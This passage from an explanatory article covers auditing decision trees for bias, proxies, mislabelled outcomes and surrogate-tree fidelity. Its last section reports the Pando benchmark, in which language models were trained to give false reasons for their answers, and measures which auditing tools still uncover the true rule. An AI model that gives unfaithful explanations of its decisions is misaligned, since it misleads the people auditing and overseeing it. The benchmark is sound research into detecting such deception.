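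The Justice Department's opinion would also put more of the burden on the people who sue. According to the National Law Review, they would have to show which specific practice caused the disparity and name an alternative that serves the employer equally well. A readable tree makes both tasks easier. In the hiring tree, a single split causes the whole disparity, and anyone with the data can try another threshold. Suppose 60 of the 150 people with gaps in group A, and 140 of the 240 in group B, were out of work for less than two years. A two-year threshold would then shortlist 510 people from group A (85%) and 300 from group B (75%), for a ratio of 0.88. These figures don't show whether the new threshold would serve the employer equally well.

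All of this requires data on group membership. The EEOC's regulatory plan for 2026 prioritizes ending the requirement that employers report workforce data. However, some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*.

### Counting errors for each group

Selection rates do not show whether the tree rejects people who could do the job. An employer normally never finds out, because it does not interview the people it rejects. Suppose this one interviews a random fifth of them as an experiment, 30 from group A and 48 from group B, and finds that half of each group are qualified. Among the people on the shortlist, 80% are qualified in both groups. The estimates for all the applicants are then:

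| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and shortlisted | 360 | 128 |
| Qualified but rejected | 75 | 120 |
| Share of qualified people rejected | 17% | 48% |

Within each leaf, the tree is equally accurate for both groups, at 50% for the people it rejects and 80% for those it shortlists. Yet a qualified person from group B is almost three times as likely to be rejected as one from group A, because a much larger share of group B ends up in the rejection leaf. An auditor who compared the groups only leaf by leaf would miss this, so the audit also needs totals for each group.

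The interviews give only rough estimates of the share of rejected applicants who were qualified. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 33% to 67% in group A and from 36% to 64% in group B. Even if the true shares were 67% in group A and 36% in group B, the tree would still reject more of the qualified people in group B (41%) than in group A (22%). In a tree with many leaves, there are soon too few cases from each group in each leaf for comparisons like these.

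### Checking for proxies

A career gap is a proxy for group membership here because it is more common in group B. A common test for proxies is to see how well the tree's features predict the group. Guessing "B" for everyone with a gap and "A" for everyone else is right for 240 + 450 = 690 of the 1,000 applicants, while guessing "A" for everyone is right for 600. The gap improves the guess by only nine percentage points, but the ratio is still 0.53 because the tree bases its whole decision on this one feature. An auditor who used only the prediction test might dismiss the gap as a weak proxy, so the audit also needs to check how much the decisions depend on each feature.

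Removing a proxy may not remove the disparity. When the tree is refitted without career gaps, it may split on a feature that carries much of the same information, such as time spent in the current job. Petal length could stand in for petal width in the iris tree in the same way. So the auditor has to repeat the counts by group for the new tree.

A proxy may also indicate whether someone meets a real requirement of the job. For example, a gap in employment might mean that a professional licence has lapsed. The employer can then check for a valid licence directly and stop rejecting people who have a gap but whose licence is up to date.

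### Labels that record the wrong thing

A label is the recorded outcome that a tree learns to predict. If the label differs from what the organisation cares about, the tree can give a clear and accurate rule for the wrong target.

The pneumonia project had this problem from the start, because the researchers wanted to know who would be safe at home but had data only on people in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged that their program had learned to predict the risk of dying in hospital, so they named its two classes "low risk" and "high risk". To decide who could be treated at home, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Patients with asthma are the clearest exception, because their low risk depended on being in hospital.

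In hiring, the label is often a past decision. Suppose the employer trained its tree on managers' earlier choices, and the managers had rejected 90% of applicants with a career gap. The leaf for career gaps would match that label 90% of the time, but it would be right only half the time when judged by the interviews. Held-out data would not reveal the difference if the same managers had made those decisions too. The tree would reproduce the managers' habits, including any prejudice.

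The COMPAS data record whether the police arrested a defendant again, so a tree trained on them predicts arrests. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

The employer could use job performance as the label instead, but it has performance data only for the people it hired. If managers hired only the most impressive applicants with gaps, the employer can learn little about the rest from how those employees perform. It therefore has to interview a random sample of the people it would otherwise reject.

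### Inputs that hide the logic

A tree shows how it uses its features, but not how they were produced. In the pneumonia database, a value of 0 could mean either that a measurement was normal or that nobody had recorded it, and Cooper and colleagues could not tell which. Caruana and colleagues found a heart rate of 0 for 91% of the patients. If a tree trained on this data had the test "heart rate below 35", it would group those patients with the few whose hearts were dangerously slow. The test would look medically sound, and only someone who knew how the data was coded would spot the mistake.

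Engineered features, which a program or analyst calculates from other features, can hide more from an auditor. For example, Krishnamoorthy's method can use the product or difference of two measurements as a single feature. The method also records which original measurements each new feature comes from, and auditors should ask for the same kind of record for any tree.

For example, suppose the employer replaces career gaps in the hiring rule with a "continuity score", the share of the past ten years that an applicant spent in paid work, and the tree rejects anyone with a score of 0.9 or less. Those applicants have spent a total of at least one year out of work, so the tree rejects much the same people as before. But career gaps no longer appear in the diagram, and "continuity" sounds like a good quality in an applicant.

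The problem is worst when another model produces the feature. If a language model rates each CV from 0 to 1 and the tree shortlists everyone above 0.6, the tree is a glass-box model with a single test, but almost all of the decision happens in the language model. The audit therefore has to cover both models.

An auditor can take a few original records, calculate every feature by hand, including any missing values the software fills in, and follow each record to its leaf. If the result differs from the software's decision, or if nobody can explain how to calculate a feature, some of the decision logic lies outside the tree.

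### Recording what remains open

An audit report should list the questions that the tree and the available data could not answer, together with the evidence that could. For the hiring tree, the list might look like this:

| Open question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Do people with career gaps do this job less well? | Performance of a random sample hired despite a gap |
| Would a two-year threshold work as well for the employer? | A trial of both thresholds |
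| Does the disparity grow or shrink after the shortlist? | Group data from interviews and job offers |

To learn which pneumonia patients are safe at home, researchers would have to assign patients to home or hospital at random. Cooper and colleagues rejected this as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They suggested randomising the doctors instead, giving only some of them access to the model's predictions. If the doctors with access treat more patients at home, and their patients do at least as well as the other doctors' patients, that would support using the model.

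## When the tree imitates another model

The audit steps above assume that the tree itself makes the decisions. Often a black box such as a neural network makes them, and the tree only imitates that model to give people something they can read. This is called a surrogate tree, and its fidelity is the share of cases where its prediction matches the model's.

### Training a tree on another model's predictions

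Suppose a bank approves loans with a neural network that an analyst can run but cannot read. The analyst builds a surrogate tree in four steps:

1. Collect cases with all the features the network needs, such as 5,000 recent applications. Whether the applicants repaid doesn't matter here.
2. Run the network on each application and record its prediction.
3. Train a tree on the same features, with the network's predictions as the labels, and limit its depth.
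4. Run both models on 1,000 further applications and count how often they agree.

*ReasonX* (2026) carries out the first three steps in a few lines of Python. A neural network labels its own training data, and a tree of depth 3 learns from those labels. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models*, which uses car insurance prices as its example, also allows the model to label a different dataset. New cases are safer because a network may have memorised some of its training cases and behave differently on others.

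If the model predicts a number, the usual measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the tree reproduces. For example, if a model predicts 2, 4, 10 and 12 for four cases and the tree predicts 3, 3, 11 and 11, the squared differences add up to 4. The squared distances of the model's predictions from their mean add up to 68, so R² is 1 − 4/68, or about 0.94.

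Neither measure involves the true outcomes. If the network wrongly refuses a good applicant, a tree with perfect fidelity refuses that applicant too.

The size of the tree is a compromise, as it is in pruning. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) writes the goal as minimizing the sum of two terms, one for how badly the surrogate matches the model and one for how complicated the surrogate is. CART's pruning formula has the same form, except that it counts errors against the true classes.

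### TREPAN and the use of extra queries

A tree trained on real outcomes runs short of data in its lower branches because each split divides the remaining cases. A surrogate tree can avoid this problem because the analyst can invent new cases and have the model label them. Craven and Shavlik built the TREPAN algorithm around this idea in the 1990s and described it in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*.

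Before TREPAN chooses a split, it considers at least 1,000 cases. If fewer training cases reach the node, it generates more that meet all the conditions on the path so far, and the network labels them. It also chooses which node to split next by

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that reach node n, and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated fidelity for those cases. Splits may take the form "at least m of these n conditions hold". The tree stops growing when its leaves are almost pure or when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 splits.

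They tested TREPAN on four tasks, using cases that neither the networks nor the trees had seen:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a C4.5 tree | Accuracy of the TREPAN tree | Fidelity of the TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (a type of DNA sequence) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
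| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the trees that learned directly from the data, though on the promoters the difference was not statistically significant. The networks' labels and the extra cases probably helped. The richer splits do not explain the improvement, because a third program, ID2-of-3, used the same kind of split without a network and did worse than TREPAN on every task.

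On the protein task, TREPAN's trees had 10 splits on average and C4.5's had 155. The TREPAN splits contained 36 conditions in total, so its trees were easier to read, but by less than the number of splits suggests.

TREPAN draws each feature separately, so the cases it invents can combine values that never occur together. On the iris data, a node for petals shorter than 2.45 cm would receive widths drawn from all 150 flowers. About two thirds of those widths would be 1 cm or more, but none of the flowers has a petal that short and that wide. Part of the tree may then describe how the network treats impossible flowers. That is useful to someone looking for odd behaviour in regions without data, but it uses up splits that could have described real cases.

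TREPAN needs only the model's predictions, so it works with any classifier. In *TREPAN Reloaded*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019) changed TREPAN's scoring to favor features that represent more general concepts, using a formal map of the concepts in a field. In a study with loan and heart disease data, people found the resulting trees easier to understand, and fidelity fell only a little.

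Decision trees are now used to imitate programs that play games. Qian and colleagues, whose Ms. Pac-Man tree was used in the reading test described earlier, let each trained program play 1,000 games, recorded every situation and the action the program chose, and trained a tree on these pairs. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the features are physical quantities such as speed and angle. The tree for one program first tests vertical speed, which makes sense to anyone who knows the game.

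### What a fidelity score leaves out

Suppose the bank's tree and network agree on 950 of the 1,000 test applications. Fidelity is 95%. But suppose all 50 disagreements fall among the 100 self-employed applicants:

| Applicants | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Others | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

For self-employed applicants, the tree predicts the network's decision no better than a coin toss. A size limit makes this kind of failure more likely, because a program that chooses splits for the largest gain in agreement is less likely to split a small group. TREPAN's formula gives a node with these 100 applicants a priority of 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05. A node that 60% of applicants reach, with a fidelity of 90%, has a priority of 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06, so TREPAN splits it first.

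Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured such gaps on real data. They trained neural networks and logistic regression models on four datasets, trained sparse trees to imitate them, and compared fidelity between the sexes or between racial groups. The largest gap was on law student records, used to predict who would pass the bar exam. In the racial group with the lowest fidelity, the tree agreed with the network 11.5 percentage points less often than overall. On the other three datasets, the corresponding gap for trees was at most 1.5 points, so large gaps are not the norm but are worth checking for.

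The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest. Training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably close the gap, so an analyst has to measure fidelity for each group even then. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends marking the regions where a surrogate is unreliable. An analyst can easily do this with a tree by printing each leaf's fidelity beside its prediction.

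High fidelity can also mean little if the model nearly always gives the same answer. When Balagopalan and colleagues adjusted the law school network to treat racial groups more equally, one version predicted a pass for over 99% of students, so a tree with no splits would have had a fidelity above 99%. A program that Qian and colleagues trained to play Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded situations, and its surrogate was a single leaf. The analyst should therefore report the fidelity of a one-leaf tree for comparison.

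Fidelity weights every disagreement equally, although some matter far more than others. In the game LunarLander, a single wrong action near the ground can crash the spacecraft, while many wrong actions high above it may be harmless. For one LunarLander program, the tree chose the same action as the program in 78% of situations, and a logistic regression surrogate did in 73%. When the two surrogates played the game themselves, the tree earned 45.6% of the original program's score and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. The logistic regression doesn't imitate the program faithfully either, since it scored almost twice as much. Qian and colleagues treat the game score as their main measure and fidelity as secondary.

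In the Congress task, TREPAN's fidelity of 95.9% means that the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 of the 435 members. Because there are only two parties, exactly one of the two models is right in each disagreement. The accuracy figures imply that the network was right about 12 times and the tree about six. The tree therefore tended to miss cases that the network had learned to classify correctly.

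Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a stronger form of the same problem in models that predict numbers. Some surrogates had high fidelity to a neural network but lost the predictive gains that justified using the network over a simpler model. In several cases, they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Trees may also imitate complex models least well, and these are the models people most need help understanding. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) tested local surrogates, which imitate a model only near one case. As the neural networks became more complex, the fidelity of ordinary trees fell sharply, probably because of the staircase problem.

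### Same answers, different rules

A surrogate tree can agree with a model on every available case without using the same rules. Suppose the hidden model is the first of the two iris trees with different roots, the one that tests petal length and then petal width. An analyst trains a surrogate on its predictions, and the software happens to break the tie at the root by choosing petal width. The surrogate uses only petal width and agrees with the hidden model on all 150 flowers. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the model ignores petal length.

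The mistake is more serious in decisions about people. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin describes, so a surrogate could match most of the predictions with a rule about race even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. The correlation would still matter in an audit, since age and criminal history may act as proxies for race, but it does not show that a model uses race directly.

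A surrogate can also make an unfair model look fair.

Rudin suggests that analysts call surrogates summaries of a model's predictions rather than explanations. The bank could then truthfully say that its network usually refuses applicants with large debts, but not that the network refused a particular applicant because of debts.

A single tree can copy some black-box models exactly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn any random forest or boosted set of trees into a single tree that gives the same prediction for every possible input. Fidelity is therefore 100% for every group, including groups that nobody has tested. Their method finds the smallest such tree.

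The smallest exact tree may still be far too large to read. Suppose nine trees vote, and each splits once on a different yes-or-no feature, for a total of 18 leaves. A single tree with the same predictions has to test features until five votes agree, which takes five to nine tests. It needs 252 leaves, whatever order it tests the features in. Checking whether a given tree matches a given set of trees on every input is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases.

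### Whether to use a readable model from the start

Rudin mainly argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should build a readable model instead of using a surrogate to explain a black box. A surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while one that matches it 90% of the time gives wrong explanations for the other 10%. People can't trust the explanation they receive without knowing whether it is one of the wrong ones.

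The bank could partly answer this by running each application through both models and withholding the tree's explanation when their answers differ. But that check would miss cases where both models refuse the applicant for different reasons, so the argument about rules seems to me the more damaging of the two.

Surrogates also add work, because the organisation has to check two models for faults. A complicated model gives people more chances to make mistakes when entering data. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

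Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, calling it a myth that they must predict better than readable models, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it let the team find and correct errors in the data.

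Several replies accept part of this. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models cannot adequately represent many real problems. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results for patients on average, even if nobody can read it. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* sides with Rudin and also calls the superiority of black boxes a myth.

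In the comparison of 21 datasets described earlier, XGBoost had a large lead over small CART trees on some datasets and none on others, so the measurements support neither side in general. Rudin would object that CART dates from 1984 and represents readable models poorly. That is fair, but stronger readable models, such as explainable boosting machines, take longer to read than a small tree.

One of Rudin's policy proposals would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A stricter version would forbid the black box if a readable model performs equally well. The bank would then train a second tree on actual repayments and compare its accuracy with the network's. If the tree does as well, the bank can use it and drop both the network and the surrogate. Rudin concedes that building a good readable model can take much more computation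 and expert time, and that companies earn money from keeping models secret.

Images and text are a harder case. The features of a photograph are the brightness values of thousands of pixels, and a split on one pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy.

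A surrogate tree also needs readable features, so it does not solve this problem. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* defends very simple surrogates for giving non-experts a general idea of how an opaque model works, but only when people can recognise the model's features. This defence does not cover the Ms. Pac-Man trees, because their features are unnamed.

Choosing a readable model does not remove the need for explanation. *No silver bullet* makes this point about decision trees, whose paths can contain redundant conditions.

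### A test with planted trees

Nobody can check whether an explanation of an ordinary black box has found the true rule, because nobody knows that rule. For the *Pando* benchmark, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (April 2026) trained language models to follow decision trees that the researchers had chosen, so the true rule was known.

Each model answers yes or no to a question such as whether to buy a car, based on ten fields, including brand, colour, price and year. The planted tree has a depth of 1 to 4 and uses as many fields as its depth. Every path tests each of those fields once, though the order and thresholds can differ between branches. Zhong and colleagues started from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and trained it on 100,000 examples for each tree. They kept only models that matched their tree on more than 95% of validation cases. They had 20 models for each combination of three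 kinds of question, four depths and three conditions, or 720 in total.

The conditions differ in what the models learned to say about their decisions:

- **No explanation:** the model learned only to answer yes or no.
- **Faithful:** it also learned to give the true reason, such as "no, because oversight = High".
- **Unfaithful:** it learned to give the right answer with a reason from a different tree, which shares no fields with the real one.

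An automated auditor then received a model's answers to ten random cases and had to predict its answers to 90 others. One language model wrote a rule and another applied it. Some auditors also received the output of one tool. The simplest tool starts the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and lets it continue. The others use the model's internals. Gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each field, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The logit lens shows which words the model favours at each layer. Sparse autoencoders break the model's internal activity into features with short descriptions, and circuit tracing maps how such features influence the answer.

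| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
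| Vote among trees that fit the ten answers | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Reading the models' explanations was the most effective method when those explanations were truthful, but it did worse than having no tool when the models gave false reasons. Relevance patching helped in all three conditions, by 3.7 to 6.4 percentage points, while the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

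Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. In the car models, whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in logit lens scores, which depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the model used that field.

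The method in the last row of the table uses neither a language model nor the internals of the model under audit. It samples many decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a vote among them. It beat gradients in two of the three conditions and came within 0.2 points of relevance patching in one. But it depends on knowing in advance that the rule is a tree, which a real auditor would not know.

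The task was much harder with deeper trees. With no explanation, accuracy with relevance patching fell from 96.6% at depth 1 to 60.8% at depth 4. A planted tree of depth 4 has 16 leaves, so ten answers leave at least six unseen. The tool still helped the auditor identify the right fields. At depth 4, the auditor's score for naming them, which penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, was 56.7% with relevance patching and 34.0% without a tool. An AI agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 ways to improve the auditor and gained only one or two more points of accuracy.

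The tree that Zhong and colleagues plant describes what a model does, and they do not claim that the model holds a tree inside it. The 95% threshold is a fidelity requirement like any other. They warn that success on the benchmark would not guarantee success in a real audit, because real models may also rely on features that nobody has labelled or that appear only indirectly in the input. They find the failures more informative, because most of the tools did not help even with a small model, ten named fields and a short rule.
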